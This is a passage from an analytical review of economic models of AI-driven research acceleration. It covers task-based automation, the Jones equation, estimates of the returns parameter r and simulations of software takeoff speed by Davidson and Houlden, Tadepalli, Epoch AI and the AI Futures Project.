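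Davidson found this persuasive against the model that uses raw compute, but less so against the one that uses near-frontier experiments. The number of near-frontier experiments has changed much less than raw compute, and he guesses that labour, adjusted for duplicated effort and declining average quality, has grown only about tenfold over the past decade. The historical evidence is therefore hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.7 between labour and raw compute, but it does not settle whether near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck.

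Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year despite the bottleneck, and says he could easily change his mind.

Companies could get much better evidence from the kind of randomised experiment that Ho and Whitfill propose, varying labour as well as compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive and propose replacing human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Under Cobb-Douglas, the speed-up from doubling both equals the product of the two separate speed-ups. If managers expected a 1.3-fold speed-up from doubling either input alone and a 2-fold speed-up from doubling both, the joint speed-up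 would exceed the 1.69-fold that Cobb-Douglas implies, which would suggest that labour and compute are complements.

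## When only part of research is automated

The labour in these equations covers many kinds of work. An AI system may write and debug code long before it can choose a research direction or interpret an ambiguous result, and people remain part of the research input until AI can do everything. Task-based models represent this by dividing research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. Their predictions differ on whether progress could accelerate indefinitely while people still do some of the work.

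### Why the slowest tasks govern growth

Aghion and colleagues model research as many tasks, each done by people or machines, and combine the tasks' outputs with a CES function. The elasticity σ now measures how easily extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. They focus on σ below 1, where the tasks are complements. For example, writing more code helps a team little if it cannot decide which model to train.

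The arithmetic is simplest at σ = 0.5, where research input is the harmonic mean of the effort spent on each task. Suppose researchers spend one unit of effort on every task, and machines then take over half the tasks and do them at unlimited speed. The researchers move to the other half and can now spend two units on each. Research input rises from 1 to 4, and better machines cannot raise it further.

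In general, if only people can do a share h of the tasks, and L is the amount of human labour, research input cannot exceed

L × h^(−1/(1−σ))

Under the Jones equation, a one-off rise in research input raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Automating a fixed share of research therefore speeds up progress only for a while.

Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of the economy. Farming and manufacturing became so efficient that their share of spending fell, and growth now depends more on services that are hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues suggest computing may be a cautionary example. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

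Growth can be faster if automation continues. Suppose machines take over 5% of the remaining human tasks every year. A fixed staff then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and its effective input grows by 5%/(1−σ) a year, which is 10% if σ is 0.5. With λ/β at 2, the technology level would grow by 20% a year with no extra researchers, as long as there were still plenty of machines for the automated tasks. This growth rate is constant, and it would rise only if automation sped up.

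Full automation might not remove every bottleneck either. Aghion and colleagues point out that some essential processes face physical limits, such as the thermodynamic limit on power plant efficiency. If a superintelligent system could make only some tasks infinitely productive, the others would still limit output.

### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much these bottlenecks matter for the US economy. They call the slow tasks "weak links". In their model, firms switch a task from labour to capital once machines can do it more cheaply, but the main benefit comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. They estimate that machine productivity has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity.

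Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private business sector would have lost all of its later productivity growth. This estimate is fragile because they had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each period. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the lower bound on the loss falls to 45%. They describe the paper as very preliminary and expect its numbers to change.

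They also calculate what would happen if AI did some of today's tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks done with infinite productivity | Gain in GDP, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work, one third of GDP | 14% | 50% | 238% |

These figures assume that output on all other tasks stays the same. They would be higher if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, as the researchers do in the earlier example. They also leave out any effect on research.

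Jones and Tonetti's full simulation includes research and lets better ideas speed up automation. In the central case, σ = 0.5 and the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Output per person is 4% above a path of constant growth by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. Growth keeps accelerating after that and eventually explodes.

In a second case, machines take over every task in finite time, and growth again explodes. In a third, people always do 3% of the tasks, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Yet the three paths are almost indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so we could not tell from several decades of growth data which one the economy was on.

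The central case explodes even though Jones and Tonetti take λ/β to be one third, Bloom and colleagues' figure for the US economy. In their model, a 1% increase in ideas raises the productivity of machines by 6.35%, and part of the extra output pays for more machines and more research. Together, these effects give a coupling exponent c of about 4.2, so the product of c and λ/β is about 1.4, above the threshold of 1.

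That result depends heavily on σ. With the other parameters held fixed, the product falls to 1 when σ is about 0.35, so slightly weaker substitution between tasks would prevent the explosion.

A product of 1.4 also does not imply a fast explosion. Using a simplified equation, Jones and Tonetti estimate the time until income becomes infinite as

1/((1.4 − 1) × initial growth rate)

With the economy growing at 1.4% a year, this is about 178 years. For something growing at 100% a year, which is close to some estimates for AI software, the same formula would give two and a half years. The explosion therefore starts slowly because of the economy's modest initial growth as well as its weak links, and we can infer little from this about how quickly AI software could accelerate.

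### Partial automation under Cobb-Douglas

If σ equals 1, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas and the ceiling disappears. With a share a of research tasks automated, research input is

X^a × L^(1−a)

where X is the amount of AI labour and L is human labour.

On fixed hardware, AI labour grows in proportion to A, so the condition for acceleration has the same form as the one for a fixed stock of experimental compute:

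a × r > 1

An r of 1.2 would require AI to do at least 83% of the tasks, whereas an r of 4 would require only 25%.

The condition is easier to meet if capital can grow. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines do a share g of the tasks in producing goods and a share a of the tasks in research. If capital grows along with output, and ideas raise output one for one, capital is eventually proportional to A^(1/(1−g)). Research input then rises with A to the power a/(1−g), which is the coupling exponent. With λ = 1, growth explodes if

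a/(1−g) > β

If the automated share is the same in goods and in research, it must exceed β/(1+β), which is about 17% for the chip industry's β of 0.2 and 75% for the US economy's β of 3. The automation threshold can therefore be low under Cobb-Douglas if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.

*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) extends this kind of model to a network of research sectors, with AI as one sector in a wider economy. Two feedback loops work against diminishing returns. In the technological loop, discoveries in one sector speed up research in another. For example, better chips speed up software research, and better software helps engineers design chips. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output funds more research. Automation strengthens both loops by making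 research depend less on a limited number of people and more on inputs that technology can make abundant.

In such a network, the product of c and λ/β becomes a matrix showing how much an improvement in each sector eventually contributes to every other sector. Growth explodes if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1, meaning that some combination of improvements across the sectors leads to even larger improvements.

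For example, suppose one doubling of software leads to 0.7 further doublings of software and 0.4 of hardware, and one doubling of hardware leads to 0.7 further doublings of hardware and 0.4 of software. Neither sector could sustain an explosion alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both double, each then gains 1.1 doublings (0.7 + 0.4), and progress accelerates.

In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' calibration, growth becomes explosive once about 13% of tasks are automated. If only software could improve, the Cobb-Douglas condition would require an r of about 7.7 for a 13% threshold, far above most estimates for AI software. Their result therefore depends on the other feedback loops as well, and it does not imply that automating 13% of AI research would make growth explosive if hardware were fixed. It also depends on σ equaling 1.

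### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli applies the task-based approach to AI research because the usual equation treats researchers as interchangeable units of effort. Under that equation, enough first-year computer science students would outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, if no single AI system can do a task, adding more AI systems does not make the task possible for them.

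Improvements in AI can then have two separate effects. They can raise capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If a system writes better code for the same cost, that counts as a gain in efficiency, because AI could already do the task.

The table shows research input for different combinations of the two, relative to what the human researchers could produce alone. It assumes σ = 0.5.

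| AI labour, relative to human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 100 to 1,000 barely raises research input, because human researchers cannot keep up on the other half. With AI labour at 10, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% also adds little, because the same compute is spread over more tasks. Research input can never exceed the sum of human and AI labour.

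To find the conditions for an explosion, Tadepalli holds hardware and human staff fixed and assumes that both margins improve as powers of the technology level:

- AI labour grows in proportion to A^η (eta).
- The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ) (mu).

If AI labour is the scarcer input in the long run, research input grows in proportion to A^η. The coupling exponent c is then η, so progress accelerates only if the efficiency return, c × λ/β, is above 1:

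efficiency return = λη/β

If human labour is the limit, research input follows the ceiling L × h^(−1/(1−σ)). Because h is proportional to A^(−μ), the ceiling rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). This makes c equal to μ/(1−σ), and progress accelerates only if the capability return is above 1:

capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Research input eventually follows the slower of the two, so an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1.

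For example, λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and η = 1 give an efficiency return of 1.2, which would be enough for an explosion with full automation. But if σ is 0.5 and μ is one third, so that each doubling of A removes about 20% of the remaining human tasks, the capability return is only 0.8. Each doubling of A then eventually takes about 7% longer than the last, as on the path with r = 0.8 in the fully automated model.

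Without any efficiency gains, extending AI to more tasks would also fail, because the amount of AI labour would be fixed and growth would slow as it does in any field that stops adding researchers.

### Estimating the two returns

Like r, each return equals a ratio of growth rates if research input and A both grew steadily in the past. All rates below are continuously compounded.

The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth:

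- 1.17 a year, from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.
- 0.99 a year, from the compute needed to train language models to a fixed standard.
- 0.92 a year, from the compute needed to train computer vision systems.
- 0.09 a year, from improvements in language-model training that do not depend on the scale of the training run.

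The first estimate gets half the weight because an explosion depends on how much it costs to run AI researchers. The other estimates share the rest equally, and the weighted average is 0.92. Tadepalli measures research input by the growth of staff at leading AI companies since late 2022, about 0.86 a year. The efficiency return is therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

This margin is too small to rely on much. Dropping the estimate of 0.09 and rescaling the other weights would raise the return to 1.26. Counting experimental compute as part of research input, as Ho and Whitfill do, would lower it to 0.80.

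The capability return is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses task length as a substitute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Since 2023, the longest time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.

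The next step is to estimate how much research consists of long tasks. Among tasks that METR had people complete, the share of total working hours in tasks longer than T falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1.31) once T exceeds four hours. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore removes about 60% of the remaining human work. Part of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, so Tadepalli attributes only 46% of it to software. With σ = 0.61, the value used in *GATE*, the capability return is

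(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The exponent of 1.31 is weakly supported because it comes from only 15 tasks, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Fitting all tasks longer than one hour gives 0.52, which would reduce the capability return to about 1.4. The value of σ is also uncertain, since nobody has estimated it for tasks in AI research. Setting only σ to 0 would also give a return of about 1.4, and using both lower values would give about 0.5.

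METR's tasks also have clearly defined goals and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks. In METR's sample, 74% of working hours are in tasks longer than four hours. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, the human share would fall from 74% to about 6% in the year after a model reaches four hours, according to the fitted curve. Companies' own records of how much research AI does should show such a rapid change, and if they don't, task length is a poor guide to automation.

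### What the 49% means

To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew values for all six inputs 200,000 times and calculated both returns for each draw. The table lists the inputs and the estimated share of the uncertainty about an explosion that knowing each one exactly would remove.

| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
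| Growth of research input | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Exponent for task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| σ between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Time-horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

The efficiency return has a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 and exceeds 1 in 56% of draws. The capability return has a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22 and exceeds 1 in 85% of draws. Its median is 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for σ and the task-length exponent extend much further below their central values than above them.

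The capability and efficiency returns both exceed 1 in 49% of draws. In another 37%, only the efficiency return is too low for an explosion. Only the capability return is too low in 7%, and both are too low in the remaining 7%.

Learning all the inputs except efficiency growth would remove only 24% of the uncertainty. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. In this model, better data on the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance would therefore be more useful than better data on time horizons.

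The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of one. The draws come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would change the result. For example, the range for efficiency growth starts at 0.42, although one of the four estimates behind it is 0.09. If that estimate were correct, the efficiency return would be about 0.1 and an explosion would be impossible in the model. If Ho's best guess of a tenfold annual gain in training efficiency also applied to running costs, the return would instead be 2.7.

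The simulation also draws each input independently. But faster algorithmic progress would probably increase both efficiency growth and software's share of time-horizon growth, so the two returns may be high or low together more often than in the simulation.

Several of the model's omissions affect the result too:

- Compute is used only to run AI researchers. Experimental compute, which could slow progress, is left out.
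- The growth rates come from different periods. The staff data begin in late 2022, while the price data cover April 2024 to November 2025.
- An AI system that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.
- People always do some of the research. If AI did all of it, only the condition on efficiency would remain in these equations.

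Leaving out experimental compute makes an explosion look easier, but the last two omissions probably make it look harder. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so it is unclear whether the 49% is too high or too low.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The models' conclusions about partial automation differ mainly because of their assumptions about σ and about how quickly human tasks disappear. The table compares the outcomes for AI research with fixed hardware and a fixed human staff.

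| σ between tasks | Share of tasks only people can do | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fixed | Progress slows |
| Below 1 | Shrinks by a constant percentage a year | Growth is steady at best |
| Below 1 | Shrinks as a power of A | Progress accelerates if both of Tadepalli's returns exceed 1 |
| Equal to 1 | Fixed | Progress accelerates if the automated share times r exceeds 1 |
| Above 1 | Fixed, but below 100% | Progress accelerates if r exceeds 1 |

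The 13% threshold depends heavily on σ. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), automating a fixed 13% of tasks can be enough for explosive growth if the feedback loops are strong. With σ = 0.5, even unlimited AI labour on those tasks would raise research input by only 32%. With σ = 0.9, it would raise research input to at most about four times its original level, which still rules out endless acceleration. Small changes in AI labour have nearly the same effect at σ = 0.9 as at σ = 1, so data from the early stages of automation may not show whether explosive growth is possible.

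When σ is below 1, an explosion without full automation requires the human share to keep shrinking towards zero. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling of A removes the same percentage of the remaining human share. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which the share stops shrinking and 3% of tasks permanently stay human. The last tasks might be the hardest to automate, perhaps because they depend on judgement or on responsibility that people do not want to hand over. Past trends in time horizons provide little evidence about these tasks.

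Progress could still accelerate greatly even if some research tasks always required people. If people always had to do 1% of research tasks, the maximum research input at σ = 0.5 would be 10,000 times what the same staff could produce alone. At 3%, it would be about 1,100 times. Progress would eventually slow in both cases, but possibly only after AI software had improved enormously.

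## Putting the equation into a takeoff model

Whether progress accelerates depends on r. Forecasting how much progress to expect in a given year also requires a starting speed and an estimate of how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden combine all three in a short simulation. It starts when an AI company has automated all its research, holds the company's compute fixed, and calculates how long each doubling of software takes.

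They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is again any gain equivalent to having twice as many AI researchers. They also assume that software has provided half of recent AI progress and growing compute the other half. If compute were fixed, software would have to provide all of the progress, so matching a year of AI progress at the recent rate would take eight software doublings instead of four.

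### Choosing the inputs

The starting speed depends on how much research labour full automation provides. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the human but thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much labour. With their central exponents, having 30 times as many researchers working in parallel would speed up software progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Faster thinking doesn't lead researchers to duplicate each other's work, so it contributes a larger factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Multiplying the two gives software progress about 15 times as fast.

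Researchers' guesses are similar. Five researchers surveyed about the same scenario gave answers that imply a 10-fold speed-up in software progress when asked about the total, and 28-fold when asked about each source of improvement separately. Interviews for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, imply 21-fold. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower central value of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. A speed-up of 8 shortens the first doubling from three months to about 11 days.

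Their central r of 1.2 starts from Epoch AI's computer vision estimate and goes through five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after its main training, for example through fine-tuning | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
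| Researchers stop getting larger hardware to design algorithms for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen in the years before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of Epoch AI's doubling time for image recognition to OpenAI's longer doubling time, which was measured at a fixed level of performance. The factors of 1.45 and 0.75 are judgements. Together, the two hardware adjustments cut r by slightly more than half, which is close to what equal weights on labour and compute would imply if both inputs had grown at the same rate. The range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, or a third of the central value to three times it.

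The simulation applies the same discount for compute to the parallel-effort exponent λ, giving p = αλ. The central value of p is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so doubling the number of AI researchers overnight would speed up progress by 23%. The range for p is 0.15 to 0.6.

The last input is the distance to the best software that could ever run on the company's hardware. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI to automate research fully will take about 10^28 operations to train. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. AI training could therefore become about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more efficient before matching human learning, and they allow for a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

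Human learning is probably far from the limit too. A brain has around 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, at one per second. If the Chinchilla finding applied to brains, a smaller model trained on more data could reach the same performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Better data and better learning algorithms might add to this. Davidson and Houlden allow for 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement beyond human learning. Their upper figure was first 14, but they cut it because some of the gains might overlap.

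The total distance is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress. No past record supports such large gains. The largest gain they cite is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model. They call the total distance a massive remaining uncertainty.

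### Running the model by hand

Two rules take the simulation from one doubling to the next:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − r₀/N

Here r₀ is the starting value of r, and N is the number of doublings between the starting point and the ceiling. The first rule follows from the Jones equation. The second makes r fall in equal steps to zero at the ceiling.

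The central distance to the ceiling, 11 years, has to be converted into doublings. Davidson and Houlden describe converting at four doublings of effective compute a year, which would give N = 44. But they also treat each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software in the simulation's unit, which would give N = 88. Their results fit 88 better, because some of their runs exceed ten years of AI progress. Ten years takes 80 doublings, and at four a year even the most distant ceiling would allow only 64.

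With N = 88, r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, at each doubling. The first doubling takes 11.4 days. The second takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 0.966 times as long, or 11.0 days. By then r is 1.19, so the third takes 0.968 times as long as the second. Repeating this calculation gives the following path.

| Doubling | r at its start | Days it takes | Months since full automation, at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
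| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 1.16 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| 24th | 0.89 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| 31st | 0.79 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| 45th | 0.60 | 43 | 20.7 |

The 24th doubling comes after just over seven months and completes three years' worth of AI progress. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which amounts to 4.4 years of progress. The second year adds only 1.4 years of progress. With N = 44, the first year would bring 3.2 years of progress.

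Most of this speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. Software improves fastest in the fifth month, but even then only a third faster than on the first day.

### How the ceiling ends the acceleration

If r stayed at 1.2, every doubling would take 0.966 times as long as the last, and software would become infinitely good after 11 months. In the central run, software has doubled about 34 times by then, and its progress is already slowing.

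The pace peaks when r falls to 1. Because r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software, this happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between the starting level and the ceiling. A higher starting r therefore makes progress accelerate more steeply and for longer. The table shows this effect with the other inputs at their central values.

| Starting r | Share of the distance covered at the peak | Peak pace, relative to the start |
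|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.3 times |
| 1.7 | 41% | 6 times |
| 2.4 | 58% | about 60 times |
| 3.6 | 72% | about 900 times |

In the last row, software doubles every 19 minutes at the peak. A ceiling limits how much software can improve in total, but simulated progress can still be faster than any company could achieve in practice.

The model's results depend on how progress slows near the ceiling, as well as on how high the ceiling is. Epoch AI's model *GATE* leaves r unchanged and multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in logarithms. Halfway to the ceiling, software improves half as fast as it otherwise would. If this rule replaced Davidson and Houlden's in the central run, the pace would peak after about 59 doublings instead of 15, and the first year would bring 6.4 years of progress instead of 4.4.

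Nobody has data on how returns behave near the limits of AI software. Davidson and Houlden say their rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen much earlier if large gains require huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

### The Monte Carlo results

Davidson and Houlden use a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs their model many times with randomly drawn inputs. They draw the starting speed-up, r and p from log-uniform distributions, which give equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so a starting speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. They draw the distance to the ceiling uniformly between 6 and 16 years.

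| AI progress at the recent rate | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

OpenAI released the first version of ChatGPT three years after GPT-2, and o3, one of its early reasoning models, three years after that. A company that made as much progress as either of these jumps in a single year would start with AI systems that already matched its human researchers. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would require either a new approach to AI or a ceiling about 30 orders of magnitude away.

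The next table changes one input at a time in the central run to show which inputs matter most. Each figure is the most progress made in any 12 months, again counting eight doublings as a year of progress.

| Input | Low and high values | Years of progress, low value | Years of progress, high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting speed-up | 2 and 32 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| r | 0.4 and 3.6 | 1.0 | 11 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 and 16 years | 3.4 | 5.2 |
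| p | 0.15 and 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The starting speed-up and r affect the result most. The value of p barely matters here because r stays fairly close to 1 for most of the year, so the pace changes slowly whatever p is. The distance to the ceiling matters more when r is high. In the run with r = 3.6, software reaches the ceiling after about eight months and could improve further only if the ceiling were farther away.

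Davidson and Houlden draw r and p independently, although both depend on α and λ. A high p combined with an average r therefore implies a high β. They defend the independent draws by arguing that past data provide evidence about r but very little about the separate exponents.

In another version of the model, the speed-up builds gradually over five years, starting from today's AI systems. Software starts further from its ceiling, and r starts at 1.7 because the last adjustment in the earlier table no longer applies. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year is almost unchanged at 59%, but the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. Allowing for the time needed to retrain AI systems changes the main results by only a percentage point or two.

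### How other takeoff models use the equation

Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023), as described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), starts before full automation. Davidson estimated how much training compute an AI would need to do all human work, using the human brain as a guide. In the model, AI takes over software and hardware research tasks as effective compute approaches that level. A semi-endogenous equation, with exponents that Davidson chose, then converts research into software efficiency. A shortage of experimental compute can slow research, but the supply grows. With Davidson's settings, the model originally forecast human-level AI in 2040. More recent data on compute and algorithms move the forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

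*GATE* applies the Jones equation to hardware and software separately, with research spending as the input. For hardware, Epoch AI takes a λ of about 0.4 from the chess engine Stockfish and multiplies it by 0.35 to get 0.14. The adjustment is needed because a 1% rise in spending buys much less than 1% more research labour. With an idea-difficulty exponent of 0.077, r is 1.8 per doubling of spending, or 5.2 per doubling of labour, close to the figure of 5 for computer chips. Experimental compute is not a separate input, so a shortage of it cannot hold back research directly. Companies in the model still face rising costs when they add chips quickly, and heat from the chips eventually limits how many they can use.

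The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* uses a series of milestones instead of a measure of software efficiency. Its forecasters estimated how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next, then divided by the speed-up that AI would provide. They inferred a value for diminishing returns from their estimate for the first gap. They held compute fixed and allowed for a shortage of compute in their speed-up estimates. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Under the Jones equation this ratio is 2^(1/r − 1), so 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 20% chance of an explosion faster than this forecast.

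The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, has since built a model around research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can speed up research even when compute is scarce, whereas faster coding eventually produces more experiments than the company can run. The model combines estimates of how much more the best researchers learn per experiment than the median researcher, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The estimate for AI's taste comes from data on how fast AI has moved through the range of human ability on various tasks. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up from taste alone takes 1.2 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. Compute keeps growing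 in this model, so AI can become superintelligent even if its taste doesn't improve fast enough to sustain an acceleration.

| Model | Law for software progress | r | Source of the value | Does compute limit progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Jones equation, with r falling towards a ceiling | 1.2 | Computer vision data and five adjustments | Yes, and the supply is fixed |
| Davidson, 2023 | Semi-endogenous equation, with gradual automation | User can change it | Davidson's own settings | Yes, but the supply grows |
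| *GATE* | Jones equation, with growth falling towards a ceiling | 1.8 for hardware, per doubling of spending | Stockfish for λ, estimates of overall returns for r | Not directly, but adding chips is costly |
| *AI 2027* | Milestones and speed-ups | About 2.1 (converted) | Forecasters' estimate for the first gap | Only through the estimated speed-ups |
| AI Futures Project | Research taste, coding and experiments | About 0.8, from taste alone (converted) | AI's past progress through the human range | Yes, but the supply grows |

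Much of the disagreement about how quickly progress would accelerate is about the value of r. If r started at 0.8 and nothing else changed, Davidson and Houlden's central run would give about 2.1 years of progress in the first year, less than half the original figure.

### Precision and guesswork

One criticism of these simulations is that they turn guesses into percentages that look like measurements. In Davidson and Houlden's model, software progress initially accelerates in about 58% of runs because the model draws r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, and 58% of that distribution lies above 1. If the central value were 0.8 instead of 1.2, with the same proportional range, the figure would be 40%. More runs would make either percentage more precise but would provide no new evidence about r.

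Davidson and Houlden largely accept this. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. They put more weight on the broader conclusion that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a new approach to AI. Whether it could easily be more than three times as fast still depends on r, since the central run falls below three years of progress if r starts at 0.8.

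The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It argues that forecasters without a model still have to make these guesses, but readers can't see or change them. It also argues that a model shows which disagreements matter most. The Project believes that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone, and its forecasters adjust the model's results afterwards. One of them, Eli Lifland, raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of fully automated coding from the model's 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy.

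The Project's revisions support both sides of the argument. Its newer model predicts fully automated coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model did, and more of this delay comes from changes to the modelling than from new evidence. For instance, the forecasters later noticed that their earlier model implicitly assumed software gains never get harder to find, which is Romer's rule. Because the forecast came from a model, they could correct the mistake and calculate how far each change moved the date. But if the newer model is right, anyone who relied on the original date expected fully automated coding several years too early.

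METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simpler model that requires fewer guesses. Because the model does not separate research taste from software engineering, METR treats the result as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how fast progress will be afterwards. If superhuman taste made AI research far more efficient, takeoff could be faster than the model predicts.

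Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, trusts the project's model less for takeoff speeds than for dates. He argues that, for now, disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about the inputs. The central run supports this view, since switching between the two ceilings changes its result more than varying the distance to the ceiling across its full range does.

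## Judging whether the equation suits AI research

Most takeoff models start from the Jones equation, so it deserves scrutiny if modelling choices matter more than evidence about the inputs. Critics have raised several objections to using it for AI research. Some affect only the most extreme forecasts, while others could change whether progress accelerates at all.

### Inputs far outside the measured range

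Economists wrote the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that in a software intelligence explosion, research input would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how big the jump could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. If expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands.

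An error in λ that hardly matters for past data has a very large effect over such a jump. If a company's staff grows 2.3-fold in a year, its research speeds up 1.4-fold with λ = 0.4 and 1.9-fold with λ = 0.8. If its staff grows 1,000-fold, the speedups are 16-fold and 250-fold, respectively.

Chan and colleagues' forecast shows the problem. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Starting from the recent pace, with software doubling every 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Their calculation leaves out the jump in labour when research is automated. With a λ of 1.40, a 1,000-fold jump would speed up progress about 16,000-fold, and the first doubling would take 12 minutes.

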